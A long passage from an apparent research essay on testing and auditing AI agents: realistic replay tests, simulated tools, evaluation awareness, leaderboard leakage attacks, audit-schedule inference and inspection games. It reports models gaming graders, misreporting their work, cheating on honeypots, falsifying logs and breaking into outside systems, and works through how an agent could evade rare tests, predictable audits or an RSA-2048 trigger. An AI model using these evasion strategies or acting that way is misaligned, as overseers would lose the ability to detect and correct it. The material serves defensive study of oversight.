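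Each replay also covers only a single reply, so an overseer could miss a violation that an agent prepares over several turns. Williams and colleagues found no clear benefit from simulating more turns, but their trials were preliminary. The ChatGPT sample excluded business accounts, software that calls the model directly, OpenAI's coding agent Codex and any conversation with an attached file, so the results mainly describe ordinary chat.

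Rare misbehaviour is harder to detect by replaying old conversations. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. If a model does something catastrophic once in 10 million conversations, a replay of a million has only about a 10% chance of including a case. An agent that ignores small opportunities to misbehave and waits for a large one would show this pattern of rare but catastrophic behaviour. Old conversations may not contain a large opportunity at all if it depends on tools or permissions that only the new model will have.

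Outsiders face a further obstacle because the best material is private. When Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. An independent auditor could still learn something from replaying public chats, but less than the developer can.

### Simulating an agent's tools

Realistic chat tests are easy to build because the user's message is already recorded. Coding agents are harder to test because they may call tools hundreds of times, and each result depends on files, networks and services that have changed since the original session. Connecting an unreleased model to live systems would make the test realistic, but the model might do the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model, GPT-5.4, make up the tool results.

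They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A discriminator, also based on GPT-5.4, read the shared beginning of a session and two endings, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. At first it mistook the simulated ending for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator more to work with:

- the record of the original session, so that an identical tool call could get an identical result;
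- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could actually run commands;
- a searchable database of past tool calls and their results;
- read-only access to network services.

With all four, the discriminator picked the simulated ending 49.5% of the time, where 50% would mean that it was guessing.

It is uncertain how far this result applies to a stronger agent. The researchers alternated between refining the simulator's instructions and the discriminator's over eight rounds, so the simulator may have learned to fool this discriminator in particular. The discriminator also could only read and couldn't choose which tools to call, whereas an agent can request the same log twice and compare the copies. On the other hand, the discriminator could compare the simulated ending with a real one, which an agent that sees only a simulation can't do.

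OpenAI had become more cautious by December 2026, when it warned in a post on how it measures alignment that more capable models are better at spotting inconsistent tool results, synthetic data and obstacles that look designed to test something. A setting that seems realistic to one generation of models may therefore be obviously artificial to the next. OpenAI applied the warning to deployment simulation too, because a simulated tool can reveal the test even when the task comes from real use.

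Developers can improve the simulator as well by building it from their newest model. But the simulator has to keep hundreds of results consistent with one another, while the agent needs to find only one contradiction. The overseer is in a much better position in chat, where only the reply has to be simulated.

### Why making tests rare does not help

An overseer that can't remove the cues that reveal a test might instead hide a few tests among many real tasks. The agent could then rarely be confident that it was in a test, but it wouldn't need to be confident to behave differently when it suspected one.

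Suppose that one task in 1,000 is a traditional test, and that the agent flags 99% of tests and 5.38% of real tasks, about the rates of the GPT-5.2 detector. A million tasks then contain 1,000 tests and 999,000 real tasks. The agent flags about 990 of the tests and 53,700 of the real tasks. The probability that a flagged task is a test is

990 / (990 + 53,700) ≈ 0.018,

or less than 2%. The agent's suspicions are nearly always wrong. But if it behaves well whenever it is suspicious and commits a violation whenever it isn't, it passes 99% of the tests. It gives up 5% of its real opportunities and uses the remaining 945,000.

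Making the tests rarer changes neither percentage. If one task in a million were a test, only about one in 54,000 flagged tasks would be a test, but the agent could still pass 99% of tests by giving up the same 5% of opportunities.

What rarity changes is whether the caution pays. Let *g* be what the agent gains from a violation in real work and *L* what it loses if it commits one in a test. If a fraction *q* of flagged tasks are tests, a violation on a flagged task brings the agent, on average,

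(1 − *q*)*g* − *qL*.

With *q* at 0.018, this is negative when *L* is more than about 54 times *g*. Below that level, the agent does better to ignore its suspicions, so the tests show its real behaviour. Rare tests with mild consequences can therefore still be informative. Only about one in 95,000 unflagged tasks is a test, so the agent benefits from behaving well on them only if *L* is more than about 95,000 times *g*. Between those two levels, the agent behaves well on flagged tasks and badly on the rest. A sanction that deprived it of a few hundred future violations would put it in this range.

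The agent still fails ten of the 1,000 tests. An overseer that investigated each failure might work out what was going on. One that only read the overall result would conclude that the agent commits violations 1% of the time, when it actually commits them 95% of the time in real work.

Making tests realistic works even though making them rare does not. If the agent flags replayed conversations as seldom as it did in the ChatGPT experiment, behaving well on flagged tasks lets it pass only about 5% of the replays, and its violations appear in the other 95%. The overseer's estimate is then almost exactly right, whether the replays make up half of all tasks or one in a million.

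The 99% figure may overstate how well an agent could recognize a test in the middle of a task. The GPT-5.2 detector was given complete transcripts, but an agent has to decide whether to commit a violation before the transcript is complete. This makes little difference for tests that open like an exam. It could matter more in long tasks, where the inconsistency that reveals the test might appear after the opportunity to commit the violation.

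### Whether recognition changes conduct

The agent in this calculation exploits every suspicion that it is being tested. Real models are less consistent. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six OpenAI models acted in a safety test and in similar situations from real use. All six behaved better in real use.

Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), a press report on the work, explains that the test measured whether a coding agent respects warnings it comes across, and that the real cases came from anonymised Codex logs. Each model respected warnings less often in the test than in real sessions, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models could often tell they were being tested. They mentioned being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, compared with 4.6% to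 23.5% of real sessions.

Success depended on what the model thought the test was for. When it correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded in 61.3% of runs. When it thought the test was about resisting prompt injection, it succeeded in only 22.8%. A prompt injection is a malicious instruction planted in material that an agent reads. An agent that mistakes a warning for a prompt injection will think that ignoring the warning is how to pass the test.

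These groups might have differed in other ways, so Hsu and Arnesen also varied what they told the agent. Telling it only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the correct objective improved the results substantially, and telling it a wrong one made them substantially worse. This is better evidence than the comparison with real use. Infobae reports that the researchers in that comparison call their matching approximate and their sample of six models limited.

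The study shows that a test can make a model look more dangerous than it is. It also weakens the case for keeping a test's purpose secret, because the results were misleading for models that failed to guess the purpose. The test could still be used to rank models because, according to OpenAI's December post, those that did better on it also tended to do better in real use.

Counting on models to guess wrongly would be risky. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reports an experiment with a honeypot, an environment built to tempt a model into cheating. The experimenter added one line to the start of the prompt, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the figures were 57% and 53%. Only four days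 earlier, peralice had written that models often keep cheating when a test is obvious.

Fable 5.2 also seemed more honest than other models on a wider set of honeypots, cheating about 10% of the time when the next-best model cheated about 30%. But it was less honest than it seemed, because in runs that looked like grading errors, it had misdescribed its own solution, claiming to use slightly different numbers from those in its code. On an ordinary programming task with a flawed grader, it exploited the flaw. peralice's impression is that it lies, overclaims and takes advantage of weak graders about as much as Anthropic's Opus 5.5. If so, its low rate of cheating on honeypots reflects the limits of honeypots more than the model's honesty.

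The evidence is thin. The experiment took a couple of days and tested the added line in one environment, which peralice chose because the line had seemed most telling there. The line is far more blatant than anything a careful test would contain. The post's original title called Fable 5.2 "very, very paranoid", but peralice withdrew it after Tim Hua objected in the comments, no longer sure that it was true.

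Hsu and Arnesen found that announcing an evaluation changed nothing, but the line in the honeypot also stated that the benchmark measured behaviour, which comes close to telling the model what the graders wanted. Both results fit the idea that a model changes its behaviour when it can work out what would count as good conduct in the test. If so, a model that recognises tests and correctly infers their purpose would look better in tests than it is, and such models will probably become more common as capabilities improve.

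Nayan and colleagues found that 35 open models complied, on average, with 18.0% of harmful requests as originally worded. Adding a statement that a grader would assess the answer lowered compliance to 13.2%, and adding a statement that the situation was real instead lowered it to 12.2%. Both statements seem to have made the models more careful, so a change in behaviour after a mention of grading does not necessarily mean that the model is performing for the grader.

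Published figures on evaluation awareness rarely show whether it makes a model behave better or worse, and cheema criticises Anthropic for this. A score of 6 or more means that awareness influenced a choice by Mythos 5.2, but readers can't tell from it in which direction or by how much. Without knowing the direction, an overseer can't tell whether its tests are too reassuring or too alarming.

TV is symmetric, so an overseer could also reduce it by making real work look more like a test, for instance by adding the benchmark line to every real task. This might discourage Fable 5.2 from cheating, at least until the model learned that the line doesn't indicate a test. It could backfire with the models Hsu and Arnesen studied, because an agent that sees prompt-injection tests everywhere may start ignoring genuine warnings.

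### Signs an overseer cannot fake

An overseer can only test situations that it can stage, however realistic its tests are. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano has argued that an agent could exploit this by waiting for a sign that the overseer can't fake. His example is the factorisation of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that a security company published as a challenge. The number is the product of two large primes, which nobody is known to have found. An agent could behave well until it sees the two primes, which it can check with a single multiplication, and misbehave from then on. The overseer can't include the primes in a test because it doesn't know them.

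Such an agent wouldn't have to recognise tests, because the primes never appear in them and seeing the primes would make it certain that the situation is real. Until then it behaves the same way in tests and in real work, so even a test that copied real work perfectly would reveal nothing. The overseer can't feasibly search for the trigger either, since finding it would require factoring the number.

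Under this policy, the agent gives up every opportunity to misbehave until somebody factors the number, which may never happen. An overseer that mainly wants good behaviour would get it in the meantime. Once the primes are public, the overseer can put them into tests too, so they are a useful sign only to an agent that passed its tests earlier and is still at work.

A more practical agent would look for a sign that is common in real work but hard to stage, and digital signatures might qualify. An agent that knows a bank's public key can check that a message came from the bank, and the overseer can't forge the bank's signature. The overseer can copy an old signed message into a test, but it can't produce a signed reply to a question the agent has just made up. To get one, it would have to connect the test to the real bank, which brings back the danger of letting an untested model act on live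 systems.

An overseer with access to the agent's internals could try to change what the agent believes instead of what it sees. Nayan and colleagues did something similar with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, pushing its activations at three layers along the direction that separates tests from deployment. The success rate of harmful requests moved by 7.5 percentage points, falling when they pushed towards deployment and rising when they pushed towards testing. Random pushes had no such effect. So an overseer can influence whether a model acts as if it is being tested, at least when the model is small. Making an agent believe it has seen the factors of RSA-2048 would be harder, because the overseer would have to find the internal state that corresponds to having checked them, and the agent may never have been in that state.

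## How agents work out the rules behind audits and grading

An agent that never recognises a test can still learn how its overseer checks its work. Every overseer has a policy on when to audit, which kinds of work to examine and what counts as a good answer or a violation. The policy usually outlasts any one task, so the agent can gather evidence about it from everything it does.

Agents can infer the rules behind audits and grading from scores and rewards, what developers publish about their oversight, and past audits and sanctions. An agent without any of these can still reason about what a grader would probably want.

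### What scores give away

A holdout set is a set of test questions that an overseer keeps secret so that nobody can fit a system to them. The first score on it is an unbiased estimate of the system's performance. But every score depends on the secret answers, so anyone who uses a score to choose the next submission starts to fit the secret set, which statisticians call adaptive overfitting.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, studied the problem in machine learning competitions, where teams submit lists of predicted labels and see their scores on a public leaderboard. They devised an attack that doesn't use the questions. Suppose the secret set has 10,000 yes/no labels and a contestant submits 1,000 lists of random answers. Each list gets about 5,000 labels right, give or take 50. Whenever a list scores below half, the contestant flips every answer in it, which would bring its score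 above half. The lists are now right on 50.4% of the labels on average. The contestant then takes a majority vote among the 1,000 lists on each label.

On any one label, about 504 of the 1,000 votes are right, give or take 16. The chance that the majority is right is therefore

Φ(4/15.8) ≈ Φ(0.25) ≈ 0.60,

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The combined list scores about 60% on the secret set and would score 50% on new questions, because the contestant has learned nothing about the subject.

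Blum and Hardt's version drops the low-scoring lists instead of inverting them, and would reach about 57% in this example. They simulated it with 4,000 labels used to compute the leaderboard score and another 8,000 held out. The leaderboard score kept improving with more submissions, while accuracy on the held-out labels stayed at chance.

With *k* submissions and *n* labels, the gain over chance grows roughly as √(*k*/*n*) until it becomes large. In the example, 100 submissions would give 53% and 10,000 would give 79%. Most of the gain comes from combining the scores, since a contestant who submitted 1,000 random lists and kept only the best one would score about 51.6%. Rounding the scores does little to stop the attack. Kaggle, the company whose competitions Blum and Hardt studied, rounded to five decimal places, but Blum and Hardt prove that the attack still works when each score is off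 by up to 1/√*n*, which is one percentage point for 10,000 labels.

The attack requires many scores but no intelligence. A developer does something similar, usually unintentionally, by trying many versions of a model on the same hidden tests and building on whichever ones score well. Information about the tests can therefore leak even to a model that doesn't know they exist and is bad at modelling its overseer.

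A more capable contestant who sees exact scores can work faster by changing one answer at a time and watching whether the score rises or falls, which reveals all 10,000 labels in about 10,000 submissions. The vote would get 79% of them right with the same number of submissions. But a score on 10,000 labels can take only 10,001 values, so it carries at most 13.3 bits, and even the most capable contestant would need at least about 750 scores to reliably recover 10,000 random labels.

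### How noise protects a holdout set

An overseer can slow the leak by adding random noise to each score. Without noise, a single label in a set of 10,000 moves the score by 0.01 percentage points, while the other 9,999 labels scatter it by about 0.5 points. The number of random submissions needed to learn the label grows with the square of the ratio of this scatter to the label's effect. In a larger set, the effect shrinks as 1/*n* and the scatter only as 1/√*n*, so the required number of submissions grows in proportion to *n*. Added noise of a fixed size, say 3 points, doesn't shrink as the set grows, so the ratio grows in proportion to *n* and the required number of submissions in proportion to *n*².

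With 3 points of noise, the 1,000 random submissions in the example would reach 51.7% instead of 60%. The contestant would need 37 times as many submissions to reach 60%.

This argument covers only the voting attack. In 2015, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proved a guarantee against every strategy, including those that choose each question based on all the earlier answers. According to Blum and Hardt's summary, one efficient algorithm from that work keeps the error to about (*k*/*n*²)^(1/5), ignoring logarithmic factors. The error therefore stays small as long as *k*, the number of questions, is well below *n*², whereas with exact scores the voting attack does serious damage once *k* approaches *n*.

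Adding noise to the scores helps much more with large sets than with small ones. Ignoring constants and logarithms, an overseer who can tolerate an error of 0.1 can use a set of 10,000 labels to answer about 100 questions with exact scores, or about 1,000 with noisy ones. With a million labels, the overseer can answer about 10,000 questions with exact scores, or about 10 million with noisy ones.

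Dwork and colleagues also published a practical procedure called the reusable holdout. An analyst works on a training set and asks the holdout mechanism to confirm each finding. The mechanism compares the results on the training and holdout sets, adding noise to the comparison so that the analyst can't learn the exact threshold for disagreement. If the results roughly agree, it returns the training result, which the analyst could have computed anyway. If they disagree, it returns the holdout result with noise added and deducts from a limited budget. An analyst who never overfits therefore uses up very little of the holdout set, however many findings the mechanism confirms.

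*Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2015) proves that no efficient procedure can accurately answer many more than *n*² questions in general, assuming a standard kind of cryptography is secure. Cryptographic hardness lets an overseer hide a random seed, but here it limits how many questions the overseer can accurately answer. The result concerns an analyst designed to break the procedure. Ordinary developers are presumably far less efficient at breaking it, but a capable agent with a reason to learn the secret answers might come closer to that worst case.

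### What developers publish

A holdout set hides particular answers, but developers often describe the rest of their oversight in public. Anthropic published a Risk Report on 14 August 2026. It disclosed that eleven months of contractor traffic had run without bioweapon filters, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The report's analysis of misalignment concentrates on eight routes to catastrophe, including backdoors in code and a model copying itself out of the company's systems, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*. Later models may well read all this in training, and could learn which threats the company watches for and where its protection has had gaps.

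A public list of threats also has a weakness unrelated to leaks. thezvi argues that Anthropic's answers to the eight threats would be strong evidence only if Anthropic hadn't considered those threats when it designed its defences, as with a held-out test set. Handling eight expected threats is limited evidence of how the company would cope with an unexpected one.

Keeping the descriptions private would also have a drawback, because outsiders couldn't check them, and a reviewer can hardly judge how sensitive an assessment is without knowing how it works. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed with much of the report but thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the alignment assessment, and it noted some low-severity misbehaviour that the assessment had missed.

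Some evidence suggests that models have absorbed the literature on AI testing. In alignment tests, OpenAI found that its o3 model used the word "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI". Redwood Research is an AI safety organisation, and o3 seemed to use the name loosely for anything to do with deception, evaluation or alignment. METR noticed that GPT-5 sometimes correctly inferred that it was being evaluated but attributed the evaluation to the wrong organisation, such as Redwood. These models seem to know that such tests exist and roughly who works on them, which is much less than knowing their particular overseer's policy.

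How much a description of an audit helps an agent evade it depends on what the description includes. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a company that reports a figure about its own system in each of 12 rounds. An auditor checks the figure against the true value in some rounds. In one version, the company adds 0.05 to the figure in every round it knows the auditor will skip. If the auditor discloses the audit dates, the audits find no discrepancies, even if the auditor picked them at random. If the auditor publishes its procedure but not the dates, the company can't time its false reports to avoid the audits, which then find some discrepancies.

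Burnat and Davidson also tried an auditor that starts with audits at fixed intervals and, once it finds a gap above 0.04, audits every later round. A company that knows the initial dates is honest on those dates, so the auditor never finds a gap that large and never adds audits. Stricter follow-up therefore doesn't help if the agent can predict the audits that are supposed to trigger it.

An agent can exploit a published criterion as well as a published date. In the simulation, the auditor allows for sampling error and accepts a reported share *m*, based on *s* records, if it is within

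1.96 × √(*m*(1 − *m*)/*s*)

of the truth, plus any fixed tolerance. Suppose there is no fixed tolerance, the true share is 0.35 and the company reports 0.40. With 1,000 records the allowance is 0.03, so the auditor flags the report. With 100 records it is 0.096, and the same false report passes. A company that knows the rule can therefore escape by submitting less evidence. Burnat and Davidson's remedy is a minimum of 500 records, at which the allowance is about 0.043.

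These companies follow fixed scripts. Nobody in the simulation has anything to gain or learns from experience, so the results show what a disclosed rule makes possible but not how often anyone would exploit it.

A study of American air pollution suggests that people adjust their behavior to a known monitoring schedule. Under the Clean Air Act, many monitors recorded particle pollution on only one day in six, following a calendar that the government published in advance. Using satellite measurements, Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, found that pollution near these monitors was about 1.6% higher on unmonitored days. The difference was concentrated in periods when pollution was high and an area was at risk of breaking the federal standard. Local governments also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which may partly explain the difference.

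An average of 1.6% is small, and most sources of pollution can't switch off for a day. An AI agent might be able to adjust its behaviour far more easily, since it can often decide on each action separately.

### What past enforcement reveals

An agent can also infer a schedule that nobody has published. Suppose that over 12 rounds it notices audits in rounds 3, 6, 9 and 12. If the overseer had picked four of the 12 rounds at random, the chance of all four being spaced three rounds apart would be only 3 in 495, or about 0.6%. The agent therefore has good reason to expect the next audit in round 15. A pattern this simple can become obvious after a handful of audits, whereas the voting attack needs hundreds of scores to make much progress.

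Chilean fish vendors learned about their inspectors this way. Chile bans the sale of fresh hake every September to let the stock recover, but many street-market vendors keep selling it. In *Slippery Fish* (2021), Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak ran a randomised trial with the government in which inspections followed a predictable schedule in some markets but not others. They also varied how often inspectors came. Mystery shoppers then tried to buy the fish, so the researchers could measure illegal sales without relying on the inspectors' findings.

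Predictable inspections were less effective and, more surprisingly, so were frequent ones. Vendors who met inspectors more often learned more about how to get round them, for instance by hiding the fish or by passing it off as frozen stock from before the ban, which they could legally sell. In these markets, what vendors learned from extra visits outweighed the deterrent effect. That would probably be different where inspectors are harder to fool.

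Enforcement can shape an AI system's behaviour even if the system has no model of how enforcement works. When developers catch misbehaviour in deployment, they may turn the case into a test and train later models until they pass. OpenAI warns that this could keep selecting for models that misbehave only where monitoring won't catch them.

Suppose a model starts with 100 kinds of violation. In each round of audits, its overseer has an 80% chance of catching each of 50 kinds and a 10% chance of catching each of the other 50, and it trains away the kinds it catches. After three rounds, on average, fewer than one of the easily caught kinds remains, compared with about 36 of the others. The model now misbehaves almost only in ways the overseer rarely catches, though it may never have reasoned about audits. The overseer was still right to correct what it found, because far fewer kinds of violation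 remain. But it would be wrong to treat a shortage of new findings as evidence that few violations are left.

This resembles adaptive overfitting, with the audits serving as the holdout set. OpenAI appears to have this problem in mind when it says it is now significantly more cautious about overfitting to evaluations drawn from real use, though it still thinks they are worth running.

### Reasoning about the grader

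Vendors and contestants in these examples learn from experience, while a language model can start from broad general knowledge about how people grade work. In one test, o3 had recorded values above a permitted limit and had a reason to falsify its log. It speculated that the scoring might use a language model to judge how believable its answer was, or look for certain keywords. It had no feedback to check these guesses against.

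In March 2026, Schoen and Nitishinskaya published OpenAI's study of metagaming, which tracked this kind of reasoning through part of o3's training. They tested successive versions of the model from a stretch of reinforcement learning that was meant to improve capabilities and came before any safety training. They gave each version alignment tests from Apollo Research, which studies scheming in AI systems, and OpenAI's internal tests of hard engineering work. An AI monitor then searched the model's written reasoning for metagaming.

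Over this stretch of training, which included no alignment tasks, the share of alignment test runs in which o3 wrote that it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The share stayed at zero in the engineering tests, so o3 had not begun to call every test an alignment test. Broader metagaming increased in both kinds of test. Longer reasoning doesn't explain this increase, because in the log test metagaming became more common while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same. Later versions also searched more often for the grader they assumed to exist.

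Schoen and Nitishinskaya found no significant improvement in o3's ability to tell real transcripts from test transcripts when asked afterwards, so o3 may have become more inclined to think about tests without becoming better at recognising them. It considered more and more ideas about what the graders rewarded. Its rate of misaligned actions went up and down but showed no clear change overall.

Safety training had mixed effects. In the task with an impossible software issue, metagaming fell only slightly, from 62.1% of runs before safety training to 58.3% in the released model. In the log test, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misaligned actions from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether metagaming fell in the log test because the model stopped thinking about graders or only because it stopped writing such thoughts down. In a question-and-answer test where a high score would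 block the model's deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misaligned actions from 1.7% to 10.8%.

That uncertainty affects the whole study, since the monitor could only read what o3 wrote. Even the written reasoning was hard to interpret, because o3 came to use words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whoever might be grading it, and the researchers had to read many transcripts to find these terms. The detailed analysis covers five test environments, chosen partly for technical convenience, and two of them push the model hard towards a goal. More recent training runs show the same trend, though OpenAI reports them in much less detail. Metagaming seems rare in real use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of internal conversations with OpenAI's coding agent and about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic.

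The motive can have serious consequences even if the reasoning is rare. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation in July 2026, and METR concluded in its August investigation that they seemed mainly to want to understand how the scorer worked. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that OpenAI had not concluded that the models recognised they were being tested. An agent can evidently care a great deal about a scorer without deciding whether the task is real.

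In its 2026 Risk Report, as Kumari describes it, Anthropic says its models may recognise evaluations more consistently, and understand their oversight better, than researchers believe. If so, Anthropic should be less confident that they can't exploit gaps in its monitoring. The company hasn't measured how much its models know. It plans to make its tests more realistic, partly by basing them on real internal transcripts. It also plans to keep using evidence that doesn't depend on realism, such as monitoring after deployment, though this evidence is weaker if a model knows where the gaps in monitoring are.

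Much of Anthropic's argument depends on its claim that current models have little ability to act covertly. It cites tests in which models were bad at reasoning without writing it down and at disguising their actions. thezvi thinks the claim is probably true for now but objects to the evidence, because a model that was good at acting covertly might recognise the tests and hide that ability. thezvi also doubts that Anthropic would notice a problem in its logs. In one evaluation, models had unintended internet access in 141,006 runs and broke into real websites in three incidents, and the company found out only when it reviewed old runs after the events at OpenAI. This oversight failure happened in a test environment, so it doesn't show how well Anthropic monitors ordinary work, but it is still a reason for concern.

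An agent can learn much more from reasoning when it also sees its scores. Suppose it can think of 1,000 plausible grading rules, one of which is correct. If it can choose work that would pass under half of the remaining rules and fail under the other half, each result halves the list, and ten results identify the rule. A person could usually state a grading rule in a few sentences, so an agent that knows what people tend to write starts with a short list. The secret labels in the leaderboard example have no such structure, so reasoning can't narrow them down in advance. A capable agent will therefore probably learn an overseer's criteria long before it learns the answers in a holdout set.

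The calculation assumes the correct rule is on the list. If it isn't, the agent may settle on a wrong rule that happens to fit the results so far. o3's many guesses about graders suggest this is common now, but more capable models will presumably make better lists.

### Slowing the leak

The obvious defence is to give less feedback. Blum and Hardt's Ladder releases a new score only when a submission beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. The margin limits how many times a score can improve, so most submissions reveal very little. For *k* submissions and *n* test examples, the leaderboard's worst-case error grows only as the cube root of log(*k*)/*n*, so it stays limited even when *k* is huge. Blum and Hardt also reran a real Kaggle competition, with 1,785 submissions from 200 teams, using a version of the Ladder that sets the margin automatically.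 The final rankings were almost the same as Kaggle's.

Contestants learn less as a result. A team gets the same answer whether its latest attempt was slightly better, no better or much worse. The guarantee also requires a lot of data. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) puts the requirement at a million samples for an error of 0.01, and asks whether a competition with that much data might do better to let participants train on it.

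The Ladder also fails if a contestant can open a new account for every submission, because each account starts without a previous best. An overseer would have the same problem with copies of an agent that share their results. The overseer would have to treat all the copies as one contestant, and probably successive versions of a model too, if developers use one version's scores to build the next.

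*Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) describes a modified voting attack that is very effective against the standard Ladder, and finds that adding noise with a standard deviation of 3/√*n* mostly neutralises it. With *n* = 10,000 labels, that is 3 percentage points, so a developer who sees only the noisy score can't tell whether a change improved a model by one point. Averaging 36 scores of the same model would reduce the noise to half a point, but anyone trying to extract the labels could do the same.

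An overseer might keep the exact score and show the agent only the noisy one. This works if the overseer only records the exact score. But if it uses that score to decide which version of a model to keep, the next version depends on the secret answers, even if no one has seen the score.

Retiring tests avoids the problem more thoroughly. If the overseer uses each set of questions once, an agent can't use scores from one set to work out the answers in the next. But smaller sets give less precise scores. If an overseer divided 10,000 questions into ten sets of 1,000, the standard error of a score near 50% would rise from 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points. The overseer would need new questions after ten rounds, and it would have trouble telling whether a model had improved or the latest set was easier. Kaggle compromised by keeping a separate set for the final ranking and releasing no scores on it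 until the competition was over. Retiring tests also protects only the answers. If the same people write the new tests with the same aims, an agent can still use what it has learned about their habits.

An overseer has to change its criteria to keep them hidden, but training depends on consistent feedback. A model rewarded for brevity one week and thoroughness the next can't learn the grader's rule or what its developers want. OpenAI's coding agents did worse on a safety test when they misunderstood its purpose, which suggests that such confusion can itself cause bad behaviour. An overseer interferes less with training if it keeps the goal fixed and varies how it checks. For example, it could tell an agent never to misreport its results and then check a different part of each report. The agent would know what to do without knowing which false statements would go undetected.

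Correction is the hardest kind of feedback to withhold. An overseer that finds a violation but stays silent, to avoid revealing how it found it, lets the agent repeat it. Retraining removes the violation but may also teach the agent what the audits can detect. Delaying corrections and handling several cases at once would make it harder for the agent to connect a sanction with any one audit, but the violations would continue in the meantime. The overseer loses less by correcting openly if it chooses audits by independent random draws, because past audits then don't help the agent predict future ones.

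## What random audits guarantee when only the draw is secret

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A key is short and easy to change, while a method that many people use for years will probably leak and is hard to replace. Cryptographers still follow this rule, known as Kerckhoffs's principle.

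An overseer can apply the principle to audits by assuming that the agent knows how they work, how often they happen, how likely they are to find a violation and what the sanction is. The overseer then keeps only the draw secret. The draw serves as the key, while the audit rate and the sanction are more like the cipher's method. Making a separate draw for each task is like using a new key each time.

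### When a violation does not pay

Suppose a violation brings the agent a gain *g* if no audit finds it. If an audit does find it, the agent forfeits the gain and also loses *L*, the cost of the sanction. The chance of this is *pd*, the audit rate times the detection probability. On average, a violation is therefore worth

(1 − *pd*)*g* − *pdL*

to the agent. It doesn't pay when this is zero or less, which means when

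*pd* ≥ *g*/(*g* + *L*).

The right-hand side is the gain as a share of everything the agent loses if an audit finds the violation. If the sanction only takes back the gain, *L* is zero and only certain detection deters the agent. If the agent also loses nine times the gain, a one-in-ten chance of detection is enough.

In the example with 1,000 tasks and 50 audits, *pd* is 0.04, so *L* must be at least 24 times *g*. An overseer that can't impose such a heavy sanction can audit more often or more carefully. Running 100 audits would lower that minimum to 11.5 times *g*, and running 50 audits that never missed a violation would lower it to 19 times *g*.

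If the overseer decides on each audit independently and has a 4% chance of catching each violation, an agent that commits ten violations has a probability of 0.96¹⁰, or about 0.66, of going undetected every time. For fifty violations, the probability is about 0.13. At this rate, audits will probably expose a habitual violator but miss an occasional one. They can still deter both if the sanction is large enough and applies to each violation found.

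The agent can also choose where to commit a violation, so a single audit rate has to be high enough to deter violations on the most tempting task. Suppose *L* is 100 everywhere, while *g* is 10 on the 200 tasks that involve payments and 1 on the other 800. Fifty audits spread evenly deter violations on the ordinary tasks, but on payments *pd* has to be at least 10/110, or about 0.09. Auditing every task at the rate payments need would take about 114 audits. With separate rates, the overseer can audit 11.4% of the payments and 1.24% of the other tasks, or about 33 audits in total. It can publish both rates, because the agent can't expect to gain from a violation on either kind of task.

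The condition takes *g*, *d* and *L* as given, although a capable agent may be able to change them. The overseer's guarantee depends on its estimates of them being right.

### Why a better model of the overseer does not help

An agent with no evidence about the draw can't improve on *p* as its estimate of the chance of an audit, however well it models the overseer. Each violation therefore carries the same risk, *pd*. If the deterrence condition holds, each one loses the agent money on average or at best breaks even, though a better model of the overseer might change which violations the agent commits.

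John von Neumann proved a more general result, the minimax theorem, in 1928. It covers two-player games with a finite number of moves in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Each player can choose moves at random with fixed probabilities. Von Neumann showed that a player who reveals those probabilities, but not the move itself, can guarantee as good a result on average as a player who learns the opponent's probabilities first. Hiding the probabilities therefore helps only against an opponent that makes mistakes, and a more capable agent will presumably make fewer.

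During the Cold War, researchers applied this idea to inspections. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the field to arms-control problems of the 1960s and surveys later uses in auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance. In 1962 Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation studied an inspector who has a limited number of visits to spread over a longer period. The inspected party can count the visits and wait for a good moment to commit a violation. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) extends Dresher's model to several violations with different rewards, again assuming that the inspected party knows everything except what the inspector will do next.

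Suppose an inspector has one visit over three days, and the inspected party plans one violation. The inspected party gains 1 if the violation succeeds and loses 1 if the inspector catches it. By von Stengel's formula, the inspector should come on the first day with probability 1/4. If the visit remains unused, the inspector should come on the second day with probability 1/3, and otherwise on the third.

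If the inspected party violates on the first day, it succeeds three times in four, so it gains ½ on average. It might instead wait to see whether the inspector comes. A quarter of the time the inspector uses up the visit on the first day, and a later violation is safe. The rest of the time, a violation on the second day gains 1/3 on average. Waiting is therefore worth

¼ × 1 + ¾ × ⅓ = ½,

exactly the same. Waiting until the third day is also worth ½. Knowing the probabilities and watching the visits don't let the inspected party do any better.

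If the penalty for each violation is proportional to what it would have gained, the inspector's best probabilities also don't depend on how many violations the other side intends, so the inspector can use them without knowing how many have already gone undetected. This helps an AI overseer, which may understand the agent much less well than the agent understands the overseer.

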